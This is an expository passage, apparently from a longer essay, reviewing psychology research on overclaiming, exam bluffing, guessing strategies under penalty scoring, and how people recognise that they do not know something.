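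*Learning More Than You Can Know* comes closer to that test. After an introductory finance class, students claimed more familiarity with invented finance terms than students in a control class. They were also more confident that they could answer questions about those terms, even though the researchers had given them incentives to state their confidence accurately. Wanting to look clever does not easily explain this, because overstating their confidence went against those incentives.

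A class in psychology and law had the same effect, and the students were still overclaiming more two years later. But students choose their classes, so those who take finance may already differ from other students. In two further experiments, the researchers therefore randomly assigned participants in an imaginary consulting job to basic training on GPS or on something else. The GPS group claimed more knowledge of invented GPS terms. They were also more confident than people who did equally well on the test about real GPS material that the training hadn't covered.

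The course seemed to make people feel more expert and to give them a rough outline of the subject into which an unfamiliar term could fit. Someone who has learned that GPS receivers compare signals from several satellites can think up a plausible meaning for almost any phrase containing "signal". That meaning may be wrong, but the person has no reason to feel they are guessing.

Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, combined 17 of their own studies and found that people who actually knew more about a topic were less likely to claim to know invented terms from it. They found the same when they compared experts with novices in medicine and in developmental psychology, and when they manipulated expertise in an experiment. Real knowledge reduced overclaiming most among people who thought of themselves as experts, who were also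 the most prone to overclaim.

*WSB's Stav Atir Explains Why We Claim to Know the Unknowable* (Malina, 2025) mentions a study in which about 39% of physicians claimed to know at least one medical term that did not exist.

This can be true even if overclaiming is a by-product of wide reading, because learning about a subject increases both perceived expertise, which encourages overclaiming, and real expertise, which reduces it. A beginner's confidence may grow faster than their ability to recognise made-up items.

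### Familiar neighbours

The other terms on a list affect how many invented terms people claim to know. In seven studies, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (OBHDP, 2025) placed invented terms among either well-known or obscure real ones. People were more likely to claim to know the invented term "reversed index" when it appeared beside "bond", "debt" and "annuity" than when it appeared beside "hurdle rate" and "realized volatility". Recognising the easy terms led them to infer that they knew about finance, and therefore that they knew the invented term too.

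An impression-management account could be stretched to cover this effect, since someone who has just admitted to not knowing "hurdle rate" may see little point in pretending to know the next term. But the researchers found that people's beliefs about their own knowledge mediated the effect, which fits sincere error better. The effect also means that two questionnaires with identical foils can produce different rates of overclaiming just because one has easier real items.

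### More time and more foils

If overclaiming were deliberate, giving people longer to think might reduce it. Williams, Paulhus and Nathanson (2002), in *The Nature of Overclaiming*, tested this with 211 students, who saw each item for either one second or four. Foils made up 20% of the items for some students and 50% for others, but the researchers did not tell the students there were any. The researchers expected both changes to affect overclaiming if it were a controlled process, because students would use the extra time to reconsider and would become choosier if many of the items seemed strange.

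Neither change affected the bias score. Williams and colleagues concluded that overclaiming is automatic and that people are probably unaware of it. The results don't establish this, because a student who wants to look well read can decide to circle a 4 as easily in one second as in four, and may not notice that half the items are invented. The extra time also had only a borderline effect on accuracy, so it may not have given the students much chance to think.

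Thinking longer does not necessarily help. Atir and colleagues (2024) found that knowledgeable people judged terms more automatically, and that this went with less false familiarity. People who knew less were more likely to deliberate, and may have persuaded themselves that they recognised a term. A student who looks at "cholarine" long enough may think of a reason it sounds right.

Five minutes after the main task, Williams and colleagues also showed the students 36 items, half of them new, and asked which ones had appeared earlier. Students who wrongly "remembered" new items also tended to overclaim (β = .28), and this link was separate from the one between narcissism and overclaiming (β = .22). Claiming to remember an item does little to impress others, so the result suggests that some people find things familiar too easily. But a habit of giving high ratings could produce a similar correlation,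 since students gave both kinds of answer on a scale from 1 to 5.

### Measuring belief and exaggeration separately

All of these experiments leave some doubt about how much of a claim the speaker believes. *Borrowed Plumes* (Kinnl, Möller and Walter, 2023), an economic experiment on teamwork, shows how to measure this. Roughly 2,800 people did an online task in which two strangers took turns sliding numbered tiles into order. Each person then stated what percentage of the work they had done.

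The researchers could calculate each player's actual contribution. A good move brings the puzzle closer to its solution, and a bad move takes it further away. A player's contribution is their good moves minus their bad ones, divided by the same figure for the team. Suppose one player makes five good moves and the other makes three good moves and one bad one. The team's total is 7, so the first player contributed 5/7, or 71%. The players knew this formula but could hardly keep count while racing to finish in two minutes. Across the whole experiment, people's claims correlated only .12 with their actual contributions.

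Kinnl and colleagues then paid people for their claims in three different ways. One group earned more, on average, the more accurate their claims were. When the claim counted for payment, the chance of winning a fixed bonus was

1 − 2 × (actual contribution − claimed contribution)²

with both contributions written as proportions, and zero if the formula gave a negative number. Someone who had done half of the work would be certain to win by claiming 50%. They would have a 92% chance if they claimed 70%, and a 50% chance if they claimed all of it. Under this rule people do best by stating what they really believe.

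A second group simply received a larger bonus for a larger claim, so a claim of 100% paid the most whatever they believed. A third group had the same incentive to exaggerate, but there each extra point came out of the partner's payment. Since chance decided which group a person joined, average beliefs should have been about the same in all three. The difference between an inflated claim and the truth can therefore be split into two parts:

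claim − truth = (belief − truth) + (claim − belief)

The first part is sincere error, which is the overclaiming that remains in the group paid for accuracy. The second is exaggeration, which is how much claims rise when people gain from exaggerating.

People overestimated their contributions even when they were paid for accuracy, and they claimed still more when a larger claim earned more. They exaggerated less when it harmed their partner, which suggests that they knew they were exaggerating. Men and women overestimated their work equally, but men exaggerated more when larger claims earned more money.

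The split applies to groups rather than individuals, because nobody made a claim under more than one rule. It also depends on participants trusting that honesty would pay best, and most of them had only a short statement to rely on because they did not open the detailed explanation of the bonus. Judging one's share of a puzzle also differs from judging whether one has heard of a word, so the gender result, for example, does not explain why boys overclaimed more than girls in PISA, where pupils had nothing to gain.

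The same design would work with foils (invented terms). One group would be paid for rating them accurately, and another would be rewarded for appearing knowledgeable. Existing studies have each done part of this. Dunlop and colleagues compared honest answers with answers in job applications, but relied on asking people to be honest. *Learning More Than You Can Know* used incentives for stating confidence but did not reward exaggeration.

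### When people pretend and when they are mistaken

People overclaim deliberately when they want something, expect the claim to help them get it, and see little risk in making it. These conditions can hold when people apply for a job that requires the claimed knowledge, or do a task that pays for every opinion. Small rewards are enough for some people. When Dunlop and colleagues paid a dollar per opinion, more than a quarter of their participants commented on nonsense.

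In an anonymous survey with nothing at stake, sincere error explains overclaiming better than lying does. Such errors become more likely when people have just done well on an easy test, have taken a first course in the subject, or are looking at a list full of terms they know, none of which requires an audience. A wish to feel clever may still influence what seems familiar, so a sincere claim can also be self-flattering.

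The two causes can also both contribute to one answer. For example, a bank interviewer might ask a recent finance graduate whether she has come across annualized credit. The phrase sounds familiar because she studied finance, and she wants the job, so she says yes. If the interviewer had promised that a "no" would not count against her, she would have had less reason to bluff, but the phrase would have sounded just as familiar.

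## When and why do students bluff in exams?

Exam candidates have more to gain from a false claim than anonymous survey respondents do, because a plausible guess may earn marks. They also have to produce an answer, as a chatbot does.

In *An Investigation of Bluffing*, University of Cincinnati psychologists Thelin and Scott (1928) gave 147 college students a test that included many trick questions, such as who wrote a book that did not exist or what a made-up word meant. Museum of Hoaxes' *Bluffing on Exams* (2007) quotes the results from a 1950 New York Times article. Every student bluffed on some of the trick questions, at rates from 5% to 81%. First-year students bluffed most and final-year students least. On average, men bluffed only slightly more than women (45.8% versus 43.4%).

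The newspaper article also described a final exam at the University of Pennsylvania, where Samuel Fernberger asked his students to define "psychoterminality", a word he had just invented. Two students wrote that they did not know it and six left the question blank. The other 21 wrote between half a page and three pages, explaining that it meant hypnosis, automatism or the behaviour of lower animals.

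Thelin and Scott defined bluffing as "pretending to have greater knowledge than is actually possessed", but a wrong answer to a trick question doesn't prove that the student was pretending. Several readers of the Museum of Hoaxes page objected that schools teach pupils to work out unfamiliar words from their parts, and that a student with nothing to lose might as well try. The site's curator replied that people who invent a definition from nothing must know they are doing it.

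Both sides may be right about Fernberger's students, who could have sincerely believed that the word existed and still been bluffing about its meaning. That belief was reasonable, since their professor had put the word in the exam. But someone who writes three pages about a word he has never seen probably has some idea that he never learned it.

Some people already blamed marking for bluffing in the 1920s. The Harvard Crimson's *Why the Bluff* (1924) reported an argument from the *Educational Review* that schools insist on a prompt answer of any sort and penalize a wrong answer no more than a missing one. Pupils therefore get used to writing "something" and arrive at college "trained unconsciously" to bluff, which is close to learned guessing.

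### Credit for a fluent answer

Essay questions reward bluffing in another way, since a marker may give credit for a good argument with few facts behind it. In *Examsmanship and the Liberal Arts* (1963), Perry describes a Harvard mathematics student he calls Metzger, who wandered into an exam hall while chatting to a friend and took a social science test for a course he had never attended. The essay question offered a choice of two books, neither of which he had read. He chose Geoffrey Gorer's *The American People* because the title gave him some idea of what it might be about.

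Metzger guessed from Geoffrey Gorer's first name that he came from an English-speaking country. He had heard that Margaret Mead, who wrote the other book, was a social anthropologist, so he assumed that Gorer was one too. An English-speaking anthropologist writing about Americans would be studying a culture close to his own, so Metzger wrote about how objective such an observer can be. He got an A−, while his friend, who knew the book, got a C+. Perry attributes Metzger's D on the short factual questions to chance.

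Perry calls this kind of writing "bull", meaning relevant ideas without data, and its opposite "cow", meaning data without any sense of why they matter. Harvard markers failed bull when they detected it and gave it high marks when they didn't, while cow usually earned a C for effort. Perry argues that good bull deserves credit because it shows that the student understands how a discipline treats evidence, which is much of what a university tries to teach. He defends the A− by arguing that if a list of facts is worth a C, Metzger's essay was worth more.

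This is a fair argument about what Metzger wrote, since his points about observers could have appeared in an honest essay that began by admitting he had not read the book. But the marker also took the essay as evidence that he had read the book, and only the factual questions showed otherwise. An examiner who wants to reward both kinds of knowledge needs to set factual questions as well as essays.

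Metzger's bluff was also vaguer than most confabulation. He gave few details about the book, so the marker had little to find wrong and only asked whether he could have "pinned these observations down a bit more closely". A language model that invents a birthday gives an exact date, so anyone who knows the right date can see that the answer is false.

### Writing beyond one's understanding

Metzger described his methods afterwards, but Smagorinsky, Daigle and colleagues (2010), in *Bullshit in Academic Writing*, followed a student's thoughts as she wrote. Susan Bynum, a high-achieving high school senior, talked into a tape recorder while writing an essay about a song in Shakespeare's *Much Ado about Nothing*. She found the play's ironies hard to follow. The recordings total about 9,000 words from five sessions over three days.

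She started with the form of the essay. She searched her class notes for a main claim and spent nearly half of the recordings generating and rewording it. Then she planned paragraphs to follow from the claim before she knew what to put in them. When she could not find the right phrase, she wrote a stopgap and promised to make it prettier later. She took the word "autonomous" from a thesaurus and misused it. She had two versions of her main claim and thought both "pretty much stink", so she put one in the introduction and the other in the conclusion.

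During the second session she said she could think of a million things to say, "but it would be BS", and that a writer needs "a decent platform of BS" to get through a paper. The researchers counted 18 moments when she recognised that she did not know enough. In one, she asked herself whether two enemies falling in love was "really irony". Her finished essay states that the play is based on irony, without expressing this doubt.

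Her monitoring was therefore working, at least on that point, but she wrote the sentence anyway because she had an assignment to finish. This was bluffing as defined earlier. Thirteen years later, as a co-author of the study, she said she had thought of it as filling space, not as deliberate deception. People can apparently bluff without feeling that they are deceiving anyone.

Talking also gave her some real ideas, such as that the song keeps the play a comedy. Smagorinsky and colleagues argue that bluffing can help students learn, because they practise a kind of writing before they have mastered it. But they studied only one student, who knew that a researcher would listen. They also inferred most of the bluffing from how she worked, because she rarely described it as bluffing.

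### When answering pays

In exams with fixed answers, we can calculate when a student should guess. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses p points, and a blank earns zero. If the student's answer has a probability q of being right, the expected score from giving it is

q − (1 − q)p

Answering is better than leaving a blank when this is greater than zero. Multiplying out gives q + qp > p, so the student should answer when

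q > p / (1 + p)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. Under binary grading, p is zero, so the threshold is too, and any answer with some chance of being right is worth giving. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about the tests developers use to rank language models.

Exams with penalty scoring usually deduct 1/(k − 1) points for a wrong answer, where k is the number of options. The threshold for answering is then 1/k, the chance of picking the right option blindly. With five options, a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point. A student who guesses blindly on 20 questions will on average get 4 right and 16 wrong, gaining four points and losing four.

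Now suppose he can rule out two of the five options on a question. His chance of guessing right is 1/3, and his expected gain is

1/3 − (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6 of a point

The usual penalty for wrong answers therefore doesn't reward students for leaving a question blank. On average, guessing has no effect on the score of a student who knows nothing, and it raises the score of one who can rule out even a single option. An examiner who wants students to answer only when they are fairly sure has to set a much harsher penalty.

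| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/4 (usual with five options) | 20% |
| 1/3 (usual with four options) | 25% |
| 1 (usual with true-or-false questions) | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |

Massengill and Shuford (1966), in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, derived such strategies for six scoring methods. Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, showed that under the usual penalty, answering never lowers a rational student's expected score. They also noted that exams with this penalty typically come with instructions not to guess, which is bad advice for anyone with partial knowledge.

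An examiner can produce the same threshold without taking points away. If a five-option exam gave one point for a right answer, a fifth of a point for a blank and nothing for a wrong answer, students would still do better on average by answering only when their chance of being right was above 20%. But students may respond differently to the two rules. In *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests*, Bereby-Meyer and colleagues asked people how certain they would need to be before answering in imaginary exams, and found that the certainty they required depended on how the rule was framed.

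The calculation also assumes that students want the highest average score. A student who needs two more points to pass, and can only guess at the remaining questions, should guess no matter how large the penalty is.

### Do students follow the rule?

Whether people guess on a test can depend on whether wrong answers are penalized. *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (Baldiga, 2014) tested 406 people in the Boston area with practice questions from SAT history tests. Without a penalty, everyone answered every question. When wrong answers were penalized, some people skipped questions, and they scored significantly worse than people who knew as much but skipped fewer.

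To find out how many questions students should skip, researchers need to know whether the skipped answers would have been right. Arnold, Higham and Martín-Luengo (2013), in *A Little Bias Goes a Long Way*, got this information by having students answer every question and mark each answer as either "go for points" or "guess". Answers marked "guess" scored zero, as if left blank. The researchers then estimated what share of answers each student should have withheld to get the highest score.

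| Type of question | Students | Penalty | Best share to withhold | Share withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 24 | 1 | 12% | 32% |
| Two options | 48 | 1 | 10% | 24% |
| Four options | 48 | 0.33 | 9% | 27% |

Students were too cautious in all three experiments. On the two-option questions, 57% of the answers they withheld were right. Since the threshold was 50%, they would have gained points on average by giving those answers. Higham and Arnold had earlier found the same caution in a psychology course, where students withheld 25% of their answers when 10% would have been best, and the gap did not shrink over three exams. That course gave students a quarter of a point for each correct answer they marked as a guess, which may have encouraged caution, but the later experiments offered no such bonus.

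Arnold and colleagues then told students how many answers to withhold and let them move answers between the columns, but not change the answers themselves. Scores rose from 43% to 48% of the maximum on the true-or-false tests and from 54% to 61% on the two-option tests. Across the experiments, a student who followed this advice would have moved up by about 11 percentile points if nobody else had followed it.

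If the students had answered everything, they would have scored only 45% and 58%, so withholding a few answers did help. Budescu and Bar-Hillel's mathematics still holds, although this result seems to contradict it. On the two-option questions, the answers that students still withheld after the advice were right only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. A perfectly rational student who knew this would have switched to the other option and been right 59% of the time. Real students can sense that an answer is bad without working out that they should switch.

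In those two experiments, the researchers calculated the advice from the student's right and wrong answers on the same test, information that no exam candidate has. In the four-option experiment, they took the number from an earlier test. Following that advice still raised scores, but by no more than answering every question would have. Arnold and colleagues attribute this to the smaller penalty, which means a few bad answers lower the score less.

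### Fear of losing points

Students may leave a question blank even when answering would raise their expected score, because losing a point bothers them more than gaining one pleases them. Suppose a student minds losing a point twice as much as he enjoys gaining one. The penalty then counts double for him, so on a five-option exam the chance of being right that he needs before answering seems worthwhile rises from 20% to 33%. If he can rule out two options, a guess among the remaining three has only a 33% chance of being right, so he sees no advantage in answering.

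The forum post *Shut Up And Guess* describes a student who refused on moral grounds to guess on a test that penalized wrong answers, even though 30 guesses would have had only about a 2% chance of lowering his overall score. On another exam, which had no penalty, he guessed freely. His friend, who wrote the post, suspected that he had really refused because he was afraid of losing points.

Penalties also affect men and women differently. *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* reports that women skipped more questions than men when wrong answers were penalised, although they knew the material equally well and were just as confident. Differences in risk attitudes explained less than half of the gap, and the gap did not change when it was made more obvious that the test was an evaluation. Iriberri and Rey-Biel, in *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls*, studied about 10,000 maths tests and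 found that girls left more questions blank than boys did when blanks earned points, which lowered the girls' scores and ranking.

Saygin and Atwater (2021), in *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests*, analysed the Turkish university admissions test and found that women skipped significantly more questions than men in the quantitative track but not in the others. Within that track, the gap was larger in maths and on harder questions, and it reversed in literature. A general dislike of risk would not explain the reversal, so students' beliefs about what they are good at may matter too. But the effective penalty also varied between sections of the test, which makes the subjects harder to compare.

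### Why the SAT dropped its penalty

In March 2014, the College Board, which runs the SAT university entrance exam in the United States, announced that it would stop deducting points for wrong answers. It called the new scoring simpler and more transparent and encouraged students to choose the best answer to every question. Education Week (2014) reported that the change aimed to remove some of the strategy from test-taking. The College Board's president, David Coleman, said many students found entrance exams mysterious and a source of unproductive anxiety. The College Board may also have had a commercial reason to please students, since more of the class of 2013 had taken the rival ACT (1.8 million) than the SAT (1.7 million).

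The main argument for penalties is that guessing adds luck to the scores. Suppose two students each know 60 answers in a 100-question exam with five options per question, and guess the rest blindly. Each can expect 68 right answers, but about one time in five, luck alone will put them five or more points apart. If both leave the unknown questions blank, they tie. But the usual penalty gives them no reason to leave blanks, because a blind guess has the same expected score as a blank. The penalty works only if students are cautious or obey the instructions.

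A penalty also makes a wrong answer worse than no answer, as it often is outside exams. A nurse who is unsure of a dose should check instead of giving the most likely one.

Budescu and Bar-Hillel nevertheless prefer to count only right answers, because the score then depends less on a student's motives and ability to judge uncertainty. Arnold and colleagues explain that under penalty scoring, a score depends on how much a student knows, how well they can tell their right answers from their wrong ones, and how willing they are to answer. Two students with equal knowledge can get different scores because one is bolder.

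Even if boldness played no part, the two scoring methods would rank students differently. Arnold and colleagues ranked 96 students twice, once with everyone answering every question and once with everyone withholding the recommended number of answers. Only 26 kept the same rank. Withholding tended to raise the rank of students who were good at judging their own answers and lower the rank of those who were bad at it (r = .68). A history exam perhaps should not reward this skill, but an exam for doctors has more reason to, since patients depend on doctors knowing when to look something up.

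Some exams let students show partial knowledge instead of making them choose between guessing and leaving a blank. In elimination testing, students cross out the options they believe are wrong, so someone who can rule out two of five gets credit for doing so. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* compared this method with ordinary penalties and found fewer blanks, less guessing and less anxiety under elimination testing, but no higher average grade. Another method lets people spread their answer over several options according to how sure they are. Petrova (2026), in *Women score higher than men on fluid intelligence tests*, describes a study in which women outscored men under this method when participants were paid for doing well.

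### What a penalty changes

Penalties make people less willing to answer. Baldiga's participants skipped questions only when the test deducted points for errors, and the scoring rule can't have changed how much history they had learned beforehand.

There is much less evidence that penalties make people better at noticing what they don't know. Researchers can separate the two effects with the formulas for sensitivity and criterion, treating a student's right answers as real items and wrong answers as foils. *No Special K!* (Higham, 2007) applied this approach to SAT questions with a penalty of either a quarter of a point or four points.

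In Arnold and colleagues' true-or-false tests, the advice made students much more willing to answer but no better at telling which answers were right. On average, students went for points on about 76% of their right answers and 46% of their wrong ones before the advice, and on 92% and 74% afterwards. Sensitivity was therefore 0.81 before the advice and 0.76 after it, while the criterion fell by about 0.7.

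Experience with penalties did not help much either. In the four-option experiment, students who took three tests without advice withheld about as many answers on the last as on the first. Those who received advice on the second test withheld fewer on the third, even without further help, but still more than was best for them. They had learned to be less cautious, which is different from learning to recognise their mistakes. Teachers have tried to train that skill by using confidence-based marking repeatedly over a course, but a penalty in a single exam only gives students a reason to act on doubts they already have.

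## How do people notice that they do not know something?

The doubts that students act on must have a source, but not knowing something leaves no trace for them to notice. Most people have never learned how many bridges there are in Oslo, or learned that they don't know, yet they can say they don't know within a second or two of being asked.

### Fast and slow "don't know"

In 1981, the psychologists Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey proposed that people decide they don't know something in two stages. First they quickly search their memory for anything relevant. If they find nothing, they say "don't know" straight away. If they find something, they examine it, and say "don't know" only if it doesn't answer the question. For example, someone who knows a few facts about Kraków and Prague may take a while to say "don't know" when asked whether Kraków is further north, because they have to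 work out whether any of those facts help.

In one set of experiments, people learned a list of statements, including some that explicitly described a fact as unknown. They were later slower to say "don't know" about these facts than about facts nobody had mentioned, even though they had been taught the right response. The statement had left a memory connecting the things in the question, so a quick search of memory found something they then had to examine.

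Klin, Guzmán and Levine (1997), in *Knowing That You Don't Know*, extended this work to stories. In some conditions, readers again took longer to say "don't know" when they had read that something was unknown than when they had read nothing about it. When they had read nothing about it, their speed depended on how familiar the question seemed.

General knowledge tests show a similar difference. In *A database of general knowledge question performance in older adults*, people took 11.4 seconds on average to respond "don't know", compared with 17.8 seconds for a right answer and 18.4 for a wrong one. They could also respond "don't remember", which took 18.1 seconds even though it didn't require an answer either, so having less to write does not fully explain why "don't know" was faster. People probably gave up sooner because less came to mind.

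Ackerman (2026), in *Its Time to Opt Out*, notes that people typically spend the most time on the hardest items, where they are least likely to succeed, and that they can save some of this time by quickly abandoning the hopeless ones. It is less clear when people should end a slow search. *Just say 'I don't know'*, a study of people looking for a letter "o" among overlapping letters, assumes that they give up after some time without gaining evidence either way.

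A quick search of memory does not rule out a well-made foil such as "plates of parallax", because someone who has heard of both tectonic plates and parallax will find something related to examine.

### "I would have remembered it"

Finding nothing is good evidence of ignorance only if a search would normally have found something. Mazor (2025), in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, gives the example of a shopper looking for a durian, a strong-smelling fruit. She smells nothing and concludes that the shop has none. Then she wonders whether her nose is working, so she sniffs a mandarin. She becomes more certain, even though she has learned nothing new about the shop's stock, because she now knows that she would have smelled a durian.

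When people have memorised a list of names, they are more confident in recognising their own name if it was on the list, and in ruling it out if it wasn't, than they are with other names. Psychologists call this pattern the mirror effect. To rule out their own name confidently, people need to know that they would have remembered seeing it. The effect also occurs with rare words, which people recognise more accurately than common words when the words were on the list and reject more accurately when they weren't.

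Mazor describes experiments in which Strack and colleagues changed this belief directly. They led one group to think that common words are easier to remember than rare ones, and another group to think the opposite. In a later memory test, the first group was more likely to call common words new and the second was more likely to call rare words new, so people's beliefs about their memory changed how they interpreted failing to remember a word.

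These beliefs need not be conscious. When asked directly, people tend to say that common words are more memorable, but their answers in memory tests often follow the opposite assumption, which is correct. People can also be wrong about themselves. In visual search, an upside-down letter among normal ones catches the eye at once, but people looking for one still check the letters one by one before they conclude that there isn't one.

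It is harder to say that something does not exist than to say that one hasn't heard of it, because the first requires knowing the subject well enough to expect to have heard of it. A geography teacher who doesn't recognize the name Norlandia can conclude that there is no such country, because she would have come across it. A child who doesn't recognize the name can conclude only that he doesn't know the country, so he has little reason to object if a question presupposes that it exists.

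### The feeling of knowing

People often feel that they know something even though they can't recall it. The best-known case is having a name on the tip of one's tongue. This feeling of knowing is useful but not very reliable. *How Do We Know That We Know?* (Koriat, 1993) reviews many studies in which people who could not recall an answer predicted better than chance whether they would recall or recognise it later.

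An early explanation was that people can directly detect whether an answer is in their memory. Koriat compares this to a computer's list of files, which shows whether a file is on the disk without anyone opening it. If human memory had such a list, it would be hard to explain why honest people overclaim, because no foil would be on the list.

In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992), Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter tested whether the feeling of knowing an answer depends on the answer at all. They repeatedly gave people two-digit arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27. Before answering each one, participants had 850 milliseconds to say whether they could recall the answer or would need to calculate it. This limit was meant to be too short for them to recall the answer first. They then had 1.4 seconds to start answering if they chose to recall, or 20 seconds if they chose to calculate.

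Participants usually chose well. But when Reder and Ritter separately varied how often people saw whole problems and how often they saw the numbers in them, the feeling of knowing followed exposure to the numbers more closely than knowledge of the answer. They also switched the operator in some problems, so people who had practised 23 × 27 might now see 23 + 27. *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (Schunn, Reder and colleagues, 1997) reports that participants were just as likely to think they knew the answers to the switched problems, which they had never worked out.

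These participants might have glimpsed the answer to the old problem and mistaken it for the answer to the new one. To rule this out, Schunn and colleagues showed people some problems many times but rarely let them answer. Five times out of seven, the screen went blank as soon as they chose between recalling and calculating. People knew the answers to few of these problems, so if the feeling came from glimpsing an answer, they should seldom have chosen to recall. They chose to recall as often as they did for ordinary problems they had looked at for the same total time.

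The scoring encouraged people to gamble on recall. A correct recalled answer earned 50 points and a correct calculation only 5, so it made sense to try recalling whenever the chance of success was above about one in ten. This can explain why people chose recall too often in general, but not why they did so more for problems they had seen more often.

Schwartz and Metcalfe, in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, found the same separation with pairs of words. Rating the pleasantness of the first word beforehand made people more sure they knew the second word, but no better at recalling it. When people had produced the second word themselves instead of reading it, they recalled it better but felt no more sure of the words they still could not recall. But in a further experiment with general knowledge questions, exposure to the answer also raised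 the feeling of knowing, so familiarity with the question cannot be the only source.

### Whatever comes to mind

According to Koriat, people judge whether they know something by trying to recall it and seeing what comes to mind. Someone who is asked for the name of the tiny principality between France and Spain may think of mountains, skiing, low taxes and a first letter. The more of these fragments come to mind, and the more easily, the stronger the feeling of knowing. People often can't check whether the fragments are right, so wrong ones strengthen the feeling too, and someone who thinks of Liechtenstein may feel as sure as someone who thinks of the correct answer, Andorra.

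On this view, the feeling of knowing is usually accurate only because most of what people remember is accurate. Koriat (1995) infers that people who misremember something will also misjudge whether they know it.

The two explanations are compatible. In Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, familiarity with the question matters first, and what comes to mind matters later, only if the question seemed familiar enough to be worth a search. This resembles the two stages of Glucksberg and McCloskey, with familiarity determining whether people give the quick "don't know".

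Familiarity can even feel like remembering. Schwartz and Cleary (2025), in *Tulving's (1989) Doctrine of Concordance Revisited*, mention work by Huebert and colleagues on whether a cue that seems familiar can make people feel that they are recollecting something when recall has failed. Someone with this feeling would sincerely report a memory, although only the cue was familiar.

All of this can lead people to overclaim even when they don't want to impress anyone. For example, when "cholarine" seems familiar to a student, she searches her memory, finds chlorine and a chemistry lesson, and rates her familiarity with it as 3. The experiments on perceived expertise suggest that she would be more likely to do this if she thought she was good at chemistry. In the arithmetic task, people soon discovered when a feeling of knowing was false because they had to produce the number. The student never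 has to say what cholarine is, so the task doesn't show her that she can't.

This explanation can't account for why people claim to know more terms when they are applying for a job, unless applying also makes the terms feel more familiar.

### Choosing which answers to give

In two experiments, Koriat and Goldsmith tested their model of how people decide whether to give an answer.

In the first experiment, 71 students at the University of Haifa took a general knowledge test with 60 questions, such as who the first emperor of Rome was. Some had to produce the answers and others chose from five options. Everyone had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and say how likely each answer was to be right. Then they took the same test again, but this time they could skip questions. A correct answer earned one shekel. A wrong one cost one shekel under the mild rule and ten under the harsh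 rule.

| | Producing answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Right when answering every question | 46.7% | 63.5% |
| Share of given answers that were right, mild rule | 76.4% | 84.4% |
| Share of given answers that were right, harsh rule | 88.1% | 91.1% |
| Right answers as a share of all questions, mild rule | 38.0% | 47.3% |
| Right answers as a share of all questions, harsh rule | 38.5% | 43.6% |

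The option to skip made people much more accurate. Only about 1% of their answers changed between the two tests, so they improved by leaving out wrong answers, not by remembering better. They also left out some right ones. When people produced their own answers, the harsh rule did not seem to reduce the number of right answers any further, but the students under that rule happened to know more to begin with. When this difference is taken into account and both kinds of test are combined, the harsh rule raised accuracy from 81% to 89% and lowered the share of questions answered correctly from 45% to 39%.

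People's decisions about whether to give an answer closely followed their confidence. The average stated probability was 89% for the answers they gave and 29% for those they withheld. Assuming that each person gave every answer above a fixed level of confidence correctly predicted 92% of the decisions. That level was about 61% under the mild rule and 84% under the harsh one. The formula for the confidence threshold gives 50% and 91%, so people adjusted in the right direction but not far enough. The 61% and 84% figures are upper limits, though, so students under the mild rule may have been less cautious than they appear.

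People's confidence in an answer was more closely related to whether they gave it than to whether it was right. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, when people produced their own answers, confidence scored .97 for giving the answer and .87 for being right. For multiple choice, the figures were .93 and .68. People relied on their confidence more than its accuracy justified, presumably because they had no better way to judge their answers.

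### When confidence misleads

The second experiment tested what happens when confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Thirty students answered 90 questions, and the mild rule applied whenever they could skip. A third of the questions were "deceptive", meaning that a wrong answer comes easily to mind. For example, many people confidently name Sydney as the capital of Australia, when it is Canberra. Another third were ordinary, and the rest were so hard that few people could think of any answer.

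The deceptive questions were harder than the ordinary ones, which could have explained a difference in the results. Koriat and Goldsmith therefore also put together a set of ordinary and very hard questions that students answered correctly about as rarely as the deceptive ones.

| | Ordinary | Deceptive | Equally hard, not deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when answering every question | 27.9% | 11.8% | 11.2% |
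| Share of given answers that were right | 75.0% | 21.0% | 63.0% |
| Right answers as a share of all questions | 22.3% | 7.6% | 8.6% |

The last two columns compare people who knew equally little. On the equally hard questions, people could tell which few answers to trust, and most of the answers they gave were right. On the deceptive questions, about four out of five answers they chose to give were wrong. Each answer they gave to these questions lost them more than half a shekel on average, which they could have avoided by not answering.

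Participants required about the same confidence before answering deceptive questions (63%) as ordinary ones (68%), so they weren't being reckless. But their confidence was strongly related to being right on the ordinary questions (.90) and only weakly on the deceptive ones (.26). Their metacognition failed even though they were trying to be accurate and had money at stake.

Koriat and Goldsmith chose these questions because they mislead people, so the experiment does not show how often confidence fails this badly in everyday life. It does confirm, as their simulation had suggested, that withholding answers helps only to the extent that people can judge which of their answers are right.

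People also give answers they don't trust. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precise their answers would be, so someone unsure when a battle took place could name a century instead of a year. When people knew little, the answers they could be confident in were often too vague to be worth giving, and they frequently gave a more informative answer that they weren't confident in. Ackerman and Goldsmith attribute this to the social expectation that an answer should be useful, and they found that being able to say "don't know" plays a key role. In these cases people's monitoring works but they override it, much as Susan Bynum did in her essay.

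### Overrating one's understanding and ability

People also misjudge how well they understand real, familiar things. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write a step-by-step explanation of how the devices work. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth and found that it was much weaker for simple facts, such as the names of capital cities. Someone who can picture a zip may not notice that he can't explain it until he tries, whereas he would notice immediately if he couldn't name a capital.

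People can also fail to notice that information is missing. Downes describes a study in which people assumed they knew enough to make a decision even when they lacked half of the relevant information.

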